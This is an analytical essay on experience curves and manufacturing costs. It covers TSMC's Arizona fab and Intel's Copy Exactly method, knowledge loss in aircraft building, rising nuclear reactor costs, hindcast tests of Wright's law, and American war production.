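
TSMC's Arizona subsidiary made a profit of NT$54 billion, or roughly $1.7 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. That exceeds the $1.25 billion in operating losses it had reported over four years, according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle*.

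Profit is a poor measure of production skill. TSMC's Arizona profit fell by 99% in the third quarter of 2025, which CNews attributes to spending on the second factory. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which also opened at the end of 2024, lost NT$6.2 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and earned NT$2.4 billion in the same months of 2026.

Subsidies also make the cost harder to see. The United States, Japan, Germany and China gave TSMC $5.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of it in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *TSMC receives record $5.1bn in subsidies*. TSMC Arizona's profit barely changed that quarter, probably because grants for buildings and machines reduce depreciation over many years instead of adding to profit at once.

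### Estimates of the cost penalty

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that chips cost about 50% more to make in the United States than in Taiwan. TSMC already had a factory in Washington State, WaferTech, founded in the 1990s. In SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, Chang recalls that he had expected costs there to match Taiwan's, and calls this "extremely naive". TSMC needed four years to get operations under control, and profit margins on identical products remained 20 to 25% lower than in Taiwan. If these are percentage points and the Taiwanese margin was 50%, a chip that sold for $1 cost 50 cents to make in Taiwan and 70 to 75 cents in Washington, which is 40 to 50% more and in line with Chang's figure.

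Estimates for Arizona itself are lower. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer there cost less than 10% more. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, which buys chips from TSMC, said the same year that chips from Arizona would cost 5% to 20% more.

TSMC publishes only the effect of its new overseas factories on its overall gross margin. In July 2026, it expected them to lower that margin by 2–3 percentage points at first and by 3–4 points later, according to a transcript from AllMind AI. It had given the same long-term range in October 2025, when it also lowered its estimate for that year from 2–3 points to 1–2 points, according to a transcript from Fintool.

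A few percentage points across the whole company can conceal a large penalty at the new sites. If those sites charge the same prices as the Taiwanese factories, then

loss of margin = s · (1 − m) · d

where s is the new sites' share of sales, m the margin in Taiwan and d the extra cost at the new sites. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a gross margin of 67.7%, so a dollar of sales costs about 32 cents to produce. If the new sites account for 20% of sales, a loss of 2.5 points means that their costs are nearly 40% higher. If they account for only 10%, the penalty is nearly 80%.

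These estimates can all be roughly right because they measure different things. TechInsights estimated the cost of processing a wafer. Most of that cost is for machines, which are priced about the same everywhere. Labour is less than 2% of it, so doubling wages would add less than 2%. Su was describing a price, which TSMC can raise by more or less than its extra cost. TSMC's guidance covers Japan and Germany as well as Arizona, and includes depreciation on factories that are still starting up.

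Unused capacity alone can make a new factory look very expensive. Bajarin's figures imply an investment of about $5,300 per wafer for a 5-nanometre factory, which doubles if the factory runs at half capacity. This extra cost disappears as orders fill the factory, even without any learning. TSMC also expects costs to improve as the Arizona site grows, which would be an economy of scale.

Buildings also cost more in the United States, and TSMC bears that expense until it has fully depreciated them. But the United States gives a tax credit of 35% on qualifying investment, up from 25% before 2026. At that rate, TSMC could spend 54% more on a factory and still pay no more than it would for an unsubsidised one.

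TechInsights' estimate is the most relevant to know-how because it excludes much of this. At a learning rate of 20%, a site that inherits three quarters of its parent's experience starts with costs about 10% higher. Wages and construction also raise costs, so if the total extra cost in Arizona is below 10%, the factory probably inherited more than three quarters. An outside model of TSMC's costs can't prove this, but the reported yields are consistent with it.

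Starting a new process in Taiwan may cost TSMC more than moving an old one abroad. In July 2026 the company expected the rapid expansion of 2-nanometre production to lower its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year, compared with 2 to 3 points for the overseas factories.

### How companies copy a factory

Goldberg (2024), in *Taiwan, South Korea's model industrial policy*, argues that chipmakers' learning is tied more to the firm than to a particular process, so a new plant can build on its parent's experience. But her research with colleagues could not compare plants within the same firm. Intel's history offers more direct evidence, and suggests that a firm has to work hard to transfer know-how between its plants.

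In the 1980s, Intel's yields dropped every time it moved a new technology from development to a factory. The *Intel Technology Journal* (1998) calls this the "Intel U", after the shape of the yield curve. Engineers used each move to install newer machines or adjust the process to suit the local factory. With one generation of chips, every factory in effect repeated the same learning curve on its own. With the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to equalize.

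Intel's remedy was a policy called "Copy Exactly!", which required its factories to copy everything that might affect the process unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. An Intel executive recalls in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024) that when the 21 people at a meeting asked to vote on the idea, he agreed but gave himself 22 votes, enough to outvote them all.

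The new factory has to match the original at four levels, in order:

1. Engineers match the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures. They copy the installation down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends.
2. They compare the result of each processing step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. They compare simple test structures that have gone through a whole group of steps.
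4. They compare the finished chips.

Each level has a statistical test. If a result differs, engineers must find the cause. They may not compensate by adjusting something else, because that could disturb an unmeasured property. Later improvements go into every factory at once, usually within a week. Engineers from both sites also inspect each other's production lines, and everyone works from the same documents.

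Intel reported that two new factories matched the development line's yields from the start, and that all three then improved together. Copying also made faults easier to find. When tiny metal lines on the chips were defective, engineers checked the few differences between the sites and within a week traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe.

The method prevents local engineers from making improvements on their own, and Intel warned against using it while developing a new process. It also depends on nearly identical machines, which suppliers such as ASML can deliver to several countries. Chipmakers can therefore buy part of the parent's experience in the form of equipment. The rest has to be passed on through documents or people, which is presumably why TSMC sent so many technicians to Arizona.

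### When know-how is lost

Under Wright's law, a unit made twenty years ago counts as much as one made last month, even if the knowledge gained from making it was in the heads of workers who have since left. In 1990, Argote, Beckman and Epple tested whether such knowledge lasts, using data on American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept only about 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next, which would leave about 3% after a year. Yards that opened later were more productive from the start, but did not seem to learn from the others once they were running.

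The loss was probably much smaller. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used National Archives records to account for differences in what the yards were building, and found far less forgetting, perhaps none.

Better evidence comes from the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses data on the labour that went into each of the 250 aircraft. The hours per aircraft fell in the usual way until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours rose. Yearly output had varied between 4 and 42 aircraft as airlines cut and restored their orders.

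Benkard therefore replaced cumulative production with a stock of experience that shrinks every month:

E(t) = δ · E(t−1) + q(t−1)

where q is monthly output and δ is the share of experience that survives. He estimated δ at 0.96, so 61% of the stock survives a year. His learning rate is 35 to 40% per doubling of this stock. At that rate, a year without production would raise the labour per aircraft by 36 to 44%.

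With steady output, the stock of experience levels off at q/(1 − δ), or 25 months' worth of production. A plant that makes two aircraft a month would never have more than 50 aircraft's worth of experience, even after making 500. Its costs would then depend only on its rate of output, as they do under Goddard's law.

Lockheed's union contract probably made forgetting worse. In layoffs, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones. When a job opened, Lockheed had to promote and retrain existing staff where possible, so one vacancy could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. A new, shorter version of the plane also raised costs, because only about 70% of the tasks were the same. Benkard tested other explanations, including a strike in 1977, but none fitted the data as well.

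Chip factories should lose less know-how than aircraft factories. Aircraft workers learn mainly by repeating tasks, some of which they do rarely. Benkard notes that semiconductor makers learn mainly by fine-tuning the process, and a company can write down the resulting settings. *Learning by Doing in a Multiproduct Manufacturing Environment*, by Egelman, Epple and colleagues, examined ten years of weekly data from a maker of high-technology components and found no evidence that knowledge depreciated, although Argote and Epple had also worked on the shipyard study.

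### Opening many sites at once

TSMC is now expanding much faster than when it started in Arizona. It is developing nearly 20 chip and packaging plants, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Its plans for Arizona have grown to 12 factories and a research centre, costing $265 billion, according to Chen's *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (2026).

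A company can send the same recipe to twenty factories, but an experienced engineer can work in only one at a time. Suppose a company can spare a fifth of its experienced engineers at any time to train newcomers, and each trains one newcomer in 18 months. Its experienced workforce then grows by 20% every 18 months and takes nearly six years to double. If the number of factories doubles every two years, the average factory has fewer and fewer engineers who have seen the process go wrong before.

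Dividing production among many sites also slows learning unless they share what they find. If ten new sites together make a million wafers but learn separately, each has the experience of making only 100,000 wafers. At a learning rate of 20%, their costs would be about twice as high as if they shared everything. Intel's method prevents this, but each additional site makes it harder to introduce changes everywhere at once.

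The newest processes are the hardest to expand in this way. The Arizona factory could rely on engineers who had worked with its process in Taiwan for more than four years. If a surge in demand required twenty factories for a year-old process, engineers at the original site would still be learning it, and the best of them would be needed there.

TSMC wants to control how its new sites operate. Elon Musk plans to build a large chip factory in Texas called Terafab, and TSMC has discussed using part of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to run any factory it uses. Musk wants Terafab to run its own factory. Observer reports that he hopes to begin volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits that the date is very uncertain. Even with its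 experience, TSMC took more than three years to get from groundbreaking to commercial production at its first Arizona factory.

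## Nuclear reactors: costs that rose as more were built

TSMC seems to have transferred most of its experience to Arizona by closely copying a factory. Builders of nuclear power plants also tried to repeat standard designs, but in France and the United States their costs rose as they built more, which is the best-known case of negative learning.

### France and the United States

French reactors became more expensive to build as more were built, even though conditions should have favoured learning. One state utility, EDF, ordered 58 pressurised-water reactors in large batches of standard designs, and by 2000 they supplied nearly 80% of the country's electricity. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, found that construction costs per kilowatt of capacity rose from about 4,200 francs in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for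 the last four reactors, all in 1998 prices. In 2008 dollars, that is a rise from about $850 to $2,900. The journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls it "a case of negative learning by doing".

Costs for individual reactors were not public, so Grubler divided each year's construction spending among the reactors being built, assuming that spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then declines. Under other assumptions, the last cost was 3 to 4.2 times the first, so costs clearly rose.

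Costs rose faster after 1983, when cumulative capacity reached 30 gigawatts, and roughly doubled while capacity slightly more than doubled. Grubler mainly blames changes to the design. EDF moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300-megawatt ones, hoping for economies of scale, French engineers modified the tested American design, and the programme ended with an entirely new French reactor, for which earlier experience was of little use. Average construction time grew from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last. Running costs, by contrast, stayed flat from 1984 on.

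American costs rose faster. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, estimated a learning rate of −115% from 107 plants, which means each doubling of cumulative capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. According to data that Grubler reproduces, the most expensive reactor to open in 1989 cost $13,807 per kilowatt in 1994 dollars, including interest. In 2020 the estimate for two unfinished reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, was about $11,000 per kilowatt, almost twice the original estimate.

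Costs could have fallen within particular designs even though the industry average rose, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard American designs with more than 8 gigawatts of capacity. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Forecasters had assumed in published work that costs would fall by 1 to 10% per doubling.

### Whether costs rose everywhere

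Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that earlier studies covered only two countries and about a quarter of the world's reactors. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Most countries had milder increases than the United States, and in South Korea costs fell by 50% between the first reactor, begun in 1971, and the latest ones. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. In a summary of the same title, the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group behind the study, points out that South Korea began by importing large foreign reactors and that a single utility designs, builds and owns all its plants.

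Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) defended their earlier work in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They objected mainly that Lovering and colleagues had used overnight costs, which are what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and accrued no interest. Interest adds a great deal to the cost of a project that takes a decade. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that it rose from about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s to about 65% for those begun ten years later. Even with the same overnight cost, that change would have raised the total by 86%.

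Koomey and colleagues also argued that the French figures left out €10 billion of construction-related costs, and that South Korea was the only country in the data where costs had fallen since the 1970s. The Korean figures came from the utility and had not been independently audited. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues noticed in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that the study gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places, although the country had only 24 in 2014. Some of the "final" costs may therefore be estimates for unfinished plants.

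Leaving out interest weakens the general conclusion more than the Korean result. South Korea has built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, so including interest is unlikely to turn a 50% fall in costs into a rise. It is harder to say whether the utility's own figures are right. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite two studies that support a milder view. One found that costs in Japan were stable from 1980 to 2011, and the other found that French costs fell when the same firm built several plants of the same model. Negative learning in reactor construction is therefore common but probably not inevitable, and it helps if one builder repeats the same model.

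### What happened on the building sites

Reactor costs can rise as more are built even if builders learn from experience, because other causes can raise costs faster than learning lowers them. Suppose experience alone would lower cost by 10% per doubling of cumulative capacity, an exponent of about 0.15, while other causes raise cost by 10% a year. If cumulative capacity grows by 20% a year, the fitted exponent is 0.15 − 0.10/0.20 = −0.35, and cost rises by about 27% with each doubling. A rising cost curve therefore doesn't imply that people get worse at something the more they do it, a claim that Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls extraordinary.

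Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to identify the other causes. They first compared 61 cost categories for one type of American plant between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase, even though the reactor design had not changed. A US government database that recorded these costs lists among the causes a stream of new safety rules, which forced engineers to revise designs during construction and workers to redo finished work.

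They then modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its direct cost per watt is a sum over its structures:

C = Σ (V/Q) · (f·p + w/v)

In reactor construction, the labour cost of installing a cubic metre of material is the hourly wage divided by the volume a worker installs per hour. From 1976 to 1987, that hourly volume fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. At the same wage, these declines raise the labour cost per cubic metre by 67% for steel and 100% for concrete. Surveyed craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, had too little room to work, or got in the way of other crews.

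After 1987 the design changed as well. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling, so engineers had to separate the steel shell from the concrete around it. The two layers had previously supported each other. Now each had to withstand forces alone, so the steel became five times as thick. The new layout also allowed cheaper steel and faster installation, but the extra material cost more than these changes saved.

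Westinghouse tried to move some of the work into factories by using prefabricated steel modules for the walls. But workers still had to join and weld the modules on site and add pipes and cables, and inspectors had to check the result. At Vogtle and another recent American project, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

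Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in containment building costs from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, and another 30% to research and design changes. The remaining 40% or so came from other ways in which site work got worse, such as poor supply of materials and low morale, which they call "worsening despite doing". These shares depend heavily on judgement, because safety was also one reason for the design changes. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987.

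Automation could reverse some of the cost increase. In one scenario, automated concrete work and better site management reduce the cost of the containment building by 34%, though it would still cost 30% more than in 1976.

### Complexity and customisation

Reactors differ from solar panels in design complexity and in how much each unit has to be customised for its user or site. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) compare 12 low-carbon technologies on these two characteristics, which they argue explain why some became cheaper much faster than others.

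Complexity slows learning because engineers can't easily test one change at a time. According to IIT Delhi's summary of the paper, highly complex technologies take a long time to refine because they are very hard to simulate or try out in a laboratory. Customisation reduces repetition, so if every site has different ground, regulators and contractors, some of what a crew learned at one site doesn't apply at the next.

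Large units also get built less often. France's 58 reactors are fewer than six doublings from the first. The 3,178 gigawatts of solar modules shipped by the end of 2025 would be about 8 billion 400-watt panels, or 33 doublings.

Budget overruns follow a similar pattern. Gilbert and colleagues report average overruns of 117% for nuclear reactors and 71% for hydroelectric dams, but only 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar plants. An overrun measures forecast error rather than the change in cost from one plant to the next, but both depend on how often builders encounter something new.

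Size and complexity alone need not prevent learning. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone* cites the fifty Casablanca-class aircraft carriers the US Navy commissioned during the Second World War. The time needed to build one fell from as much as 277 days to 101, with a fitted learning rate of 22%. The carriers were all of one class, and the shipbuilders didn't have to adapt each one to a different site.

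### Why linked parts improve slowly

*Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show how a product's complexity affects reductions in its cost. In the model, a product consists of parts, each with its own cost. A designer picks a part and tries a new version of it, which also changes the cost of every part that depends on it. The model draws these new costs at random, and the designer keeps the change only if the total cost falls.

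In the simplest case, the parts form separate groups of d parts, and changing any one of them changes the whole group. Suppose each new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the group's total cost C has already fallen below 1. The chance that d random costs add up to less than C is

C^d / d!

A successful attempt lowers C by C/(d + 1) on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore proportional to C^(d+1), and after many attempts t the cost follows

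C ∝ t^(−1/d)

If the number of attempts grows in proportion to cumulative production, cost follows Wright's law with an exponent of 1/d. Independent parts (d = 1) give a learning rate of 50%, groups of three give 21%, and groups of ten give 7%.

If a product's parts are independent, halving its cost makes the next improvement twice as hard to find. With ten linked parts, halving the cost makes the next improvement 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as hard to find, because a new design must do well on nearly all ten at once. In a product with a less regular structure, the exponent depends on the part that is hardest to improve. Each part has a smallest group of changes that can improve it, and the largest of these groups determines how fast the whole product gets cheaper in the long run.

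In the AP1000, a change to the cooling system also changed the walls, which is the kind of link between components that the model describes. But the model can't explain negative learning, because the designer in the model can reject any change that raises the total cost. A reactor builder has to comply with new safety rules and can't reject the extra costs of a badly run building site.

### Solar modules, chips, robots and chip factories

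Solar modules are at the favourable end of both scales. A module has few kinds of parts, and the same design works on a roof in Spain or in a field in Texas. Manufacturers can also change the glass or the wiring without redesigning the cell.

A chip is much more complex, because hundreds of processing steps affect one another, but it needs no customisation once the design is finished. A factory repeats the steps on thousands of wafers a week and can test a change on a few of them. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, a complex product needs many more attempts to achieve the same cost reduction. A chip factory can make those attempts quickly, while a reactor builder may wait years for the next one.

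Robots probably fall between solar modules and reactors in complexity. An arm bolted to a factory floor uses motors and gearboxes that suppliers can improve separately. A walking robot's parts depend more on each other, since a heavier hand needs a stronger shoulder, which needs a bigger battery, which the legs have to carry. Factories can build identical copies of either kind, but fitting a robot into a particular workplace takes customisation, so the cost of an installed robot may fall more slowly than the cost of the robot itself.

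Chip factories are closer to reactors because they are large, complex and built on site. Each new generation of chips also requires different equipment, so the cost of a given amount of capacity has risen sharply, as Bajarin's estimates show. Intel's copying method reduces customisation within one generation, but the next generation still needs a more expensive factory. A mass-produced good can have a steep learning curve even when the plant that makes it has none, since the chips from an expensive new factory can still get cheaper quickly as yields rise.

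In an industrial explosion, the learning curve for factories matters as well as the one for their products. Suppose a $2 billion factory makes 100,000 robots a year at $40,000 each. After five doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 20%, a robot costs about $13,000. If factories have not become cheaper, adding capacity for another 100,000 robots a year still costs $2 billion, which is now the cost of about 150,000 robots, up from 50,000 at the start. Factories would get cheaper too if most of their cost were robots and other standard machines, but much less so if most of it were foundations, clean rooms and power connections that crews have to build anew at every site.

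## How accurate past forecasts from experience curves have been

Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. A mechanical rule such as Wright's law might do better, but a good fit to old data can't prove that, because the curve was chosen to match those data. Hindcasting is a fairer test. Researchers fit the curve only to data from before a chosen past year, forecast the years that followed and compare the forecasts with what happened.

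### Six formulas and 62 products

Nagy and colleagues hindcast the costs of 62 products, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies. Each record covered 10 to 39 years of prices or costs and production, without gaps. The researchers compared six formulas, in which cost depends on:

- cumulative production (Wright's law)
- cumulative production up to the previous year
- time (the generalised Moore's law)
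- annual output (Goddard's law)
- annual output and earlier cumulative production
- time and cumulative production

They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, so a forecast that was twice the actual cost counted as much as one that was half of it. The square root of this error grew roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead:

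√|error| ≈ a + b · (years ahead)

For the five formulas they kept, a ranged from 0.16 to 0.19 and b from 0.024 to 0.028. With base-10 logarithms and mid-range values of a and b, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 2.9 after twenty.

Nagy and colleagues dropped the last formula because its forecasts had large, erratic errors, even though it fitted past data well. It was the only formula that tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

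Wright's law narrowly gave the best forecasts. Goddard's law was significantly worse at short horizons, and the generalised Moore's law was worse than Wright's at long horizons, with borderline significance. The choice of product mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. At an average a, the typical 20-year error rises from a factor of 2.7 to 3.5 between the formulas with the lowest and highest b, and from a factor of 1.3 to about 9 between the most and least predictable products.

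The test also gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the actual production figures for later years. The law predicts cost from cumulative production, so a real forecaster would have to guess those figures, whereas the generalised Moore's law needs only the date.

### Random shocks

Lafond and colleagues examined 51 products with a model in which random shocks to cost are permanent:

change in log cost = −w · (change in log cumulative production) + shock

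If a shortage raises the price by 10% this year, the model raises every later forecast by 10%. An ordinary regression would forecast a return to the old trend line. The researchers fitted the model to six years of data at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, again treating later production as known. The errors were about as large as the model predicted.

When cumulative production grows steadily, the variance of the forecast error (in natural logarithms) is approximately

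V = σ² · (1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²) · (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the volatility (the typical size of a yearly shock), τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. Shocks often carry over partly into the next year. Lafond and colleagues put this effect, ρ, at 0.19, which makes the variance 37% larger. The τ term reflects future shocks, which accumulate over time. The τ²/m term reflects error in the fitted learning rate, which matters more for longer forecasts and shorter records.

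### Ten doublings from ten years of data

Suppose a product has ten yearly cost figures, which give nine yearly changes, and a fitted learning rate of 20%. If its cumulative production keeps doubling every two years, it will double ten times in 20 years, and the central forecast is that cost will fall to 10.7% of its present level.

The range around that forecast depends on the volatility. Farmer and Lafond found that products that improve faster are also more volatile, with σ equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. This product's cost falls at a rate of about 0.11 a year, so σ is about 0.105. The formula gives

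V = 0.105² × 1.37 × (20 + 400/9) ≈ 0.97

The standard deviation is then 0.985, and the 95% range extends from the central forecast divided by 6.9 to that forecast multiplied by 6.9. If the product costs $1,000 today, the central forecast is $107, with a range of $16 to $741.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the learning rate itself. With so short a record, a fitted rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 6% and 32%. The range changes as follows if one assumption changes at a time:

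| Case | 95% range, as a share of today's cost |
|---|---|
| The example above | 1.6–74% |
| Volatility of the median product in the data (0.07) | 3.0–39% |
| Volatility of solar panels (0.145) | 0.7–155% |
| 41 years of data instead of ten | 2.9–40% |
| Ten doublings in ten years instead of twenty | 1.8–63% |

The surge in production in the last row hardly narrows the range. Fewer years pass, so fewer shocks accumulate, but the forecaster still has to extrapolate ten doublings from a record of only four and a half. This row uses a more general version of the formula, which allows growth to change. All five ranges are somewhat too narrow, because ten years of data also give only a rough estimate of the volatility.

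### Why the tests barely separate the two laws

Sahal's identity implies that researchers can distinguish Wright's law from the generalised Moore's law only when cumulative production grows irregularly. If costs fell faster in boom years and slower in slumps, that would favour Wright's law, and the variation would also make estimates of the learning rate more precise.

Booms and slumps in yearly output largely disappear when one adds up the years, however. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation for this effect:

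σₓ ≈ σ_q · √tanh(g/2)

where σ_q is the volatility of yearly output, g its average growth rate and σₓ the volatility of growth in cumulative production. If output grows by 10% a year on average but typically misses that figure by 10 percentage points, growth in cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. As a result, the two laws usually made similar errors in the same direction. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, for which there were few forecasts.

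Growth in cumulative production fluctuated most for laser diodes, wind turbines, magnesium and titanium sponge (the raw form of the metal). Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of the yearly change in cost Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law each left unexplained. Wright's law did clearly better for titanium, with a residual of 0.075 against 0.099. The two laws were about equal for magnesium, and the generalised Moore's law did slightly better for laser diodes and wind turbines. Four products are too few to show which law is better, particularly as falling costs may themselves have caused some of the booms in production.

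Other studies also disagree. Lafond and colleagues cite Alberth (2008), who found experience curves much better than a time trend, and Magee and colleagues (2016), who found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. But Magee and colleagues measured experience by yearly patents, which are a poor substitute for production.

Almost none of this evidence covers a demand surge, which is when the choice of law matters most. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few products with irregular growth to show which law would hold if production suddenly sped up. The error ranges above therefore apply to a surge only if experience causes the decline, and hindcasting under steady growth cannot establish that it does.

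### Products that never got cheaper

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, gas-fired power plants, corn and cane sugar. Lafond and colleagues took their 51 products from the remaining 53.

This selection makes the forecasts look more reliable than they were. The researchers judged each technology by its whole record, including the years the forecasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear power would be one of the exceptions. The published error ranges therefore apply only to products that keep improving. A forecaster with a new product also needs to allow for the chance that it won't improve, as a fifth of the technologies in this collection didn't.

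Even the original 66 are unlikely to be typical. The data come largely from published studies, and researchers have more reason to publish a curve that slopes down. Nagy and colleagues did not screen out products that failed to improve, but they required at least ten years of unbroken data, which excludes products that makers abandoned early. Lafond and colleagues concede that their data probably have "a strong sample bias". They also think such a bias almost certainly affected the early studies that found a learning rate of 20%.

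The mix of products is also narrow. About 40 of the 51 are chemicals, plastics or metals, and many of those records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Very few of the products are machines assembled from many parts, so the tests provide little direct evidence about robots.

Our World in Data goes further and claims, without giving a source, that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, with bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. The claim is plausible for prices over time, though a flat price doesn't necessarily contradict the law. If cumulative production of a mature good grows by 2% a year, it takes 35 years to double. At a learning rate of 20%, the good's cost would fall by only 0.6% a year, which is too little to detect in 20 years of data with a yearly volatility of 5%. Some of the 13 excluded products may therefore have had ordinary learning rates but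 too few doublings to reveal them. This doesn't explain nuclear power, whose cost rose steeply while cumulative production was growing fast.

### The case for using the forecasts anyway

A forecast with a wide range can still be better than the alternatives. Way, Ives and colleagues made a strong case for this in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). They forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (which make hydrogen from water), using methods that had been tested on past data for more than 50 technologies. They compared the cost of the world's energy system in three scenarios and concluded that switching rapidly to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars over continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting damage from climate change.

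Way and colleagues base their argument partly on the record of competing models. They point out that most models of energy and the economy had underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. Few of those models came with a tested error range, so their users could not know how far wrong they might be.

The conclusion about a rapid switch depends on more than accurate forecasts, however, because it compares futures with different amounts of production. Suppose one scenario has three more doublings of solar production than another by the same date. At a learning rate of 20%, Wright's law makes panels 49% cheaper in the faster scenario. Under the generalised Moore's law, they cost the same in both. The two laws have performed almost equally well in hindcasts, so hindcasts cannot show how much of that 49% difference the extra production would cause. A fast transition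 could still save money if solar power became cheap for other reasons, but building faster would then account for less of the saving.

Future production is also very uncertain. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, give a 90% probability that solar panels will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2050. The upper figure is 16 times the lower one, or four doublings. If cumulative production varied by the same factor, a 20% learning rate would make the cost at the lowest production about 2.4 times the cost at the highest, even with no error in the learning rate. Their method assumes that technologies spread along an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns that such curves describe regularities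 rather than causes, and that overconfident fits are especially likely for young technologies.

### Solar and battery prices since

Solar prices have fallen faster than these methods would have predicted. In 2013, when modules cost $0.82 per watt, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would be no cheaper by 2030 at roughly 5%. If the earlier decline of about 10% a year had continued from 2013, modules would have cost around $0.25 per watt in 2025. The actual price at the end of that year was about $0.09.

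Wright's law does only a little better, even with a later start. Our World in Data's solar price series ends in 2019 at $0.38 per watt, with a fitted learning rate of 23.7%. Cumulative production then grew about five and a half times by the end of 2025, which should have brought the price down to $0.19. With solar's volatility of 0.145 and 43 years of data, the formula of Lafond and colleagues gives a 95% range of $0.08 to $0.46. The actual price was near the bottom of that range, and adjusting for inflation since 2019 would probably put it just below the range. The glut of modules explains part of the error.

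For batteries, the accuracy of a forecast depends on its starting year. If cumulative production grew by 30% a year, a forecast using a 19% learning rate would have predicted a fall in the average pack price from $151 per kilowatt-hour in 2022 to about $110 in 2026. BloombergNEF's survey found $117, which is close given four years of inflation. But materials were expensive in 2022, and the same forecast made from the 2021 price of about $141 would have predicted $95 for 2026.

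## American war production: whether a surge in demand speeds cost reduction

American defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The government ordered more weapons because of the war, not because they had become cheaper, and it reduced its orders before the war ended. The war is therefore a good test of whether a sudden increase in production makes costs fall faster, which cannot be tested with hindcasts from periods of steady growth.

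In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond and colleagues use American war production to test whether a surge in demand speeds cost reduction. They conclude that production experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

### Orders that did not depend on price

In 1940 the officials who placed war contracts used twelve criteria, including price. By March 1942 they used three: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Reverse causality, in which falling costs attract more orders, was therefore much weaker than in an ordinary market.

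Wartime output rose and then fell, so cumulative production did not grow steadily over time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month that September and made far fewer by the following spring. Labour hours per car fell throughout. Plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes, they lie close to a straight line, as Wright's law predicts. Under Goddard's law, they should have risen when output dropped.

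Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle did not follow this pattern. Mishina found that its productivity stopped improving once the plant scaled down, and he rejected cumulative production as the cause of the earlier gains. Lafond and colleagues did not find the same in their much larger collection of products.

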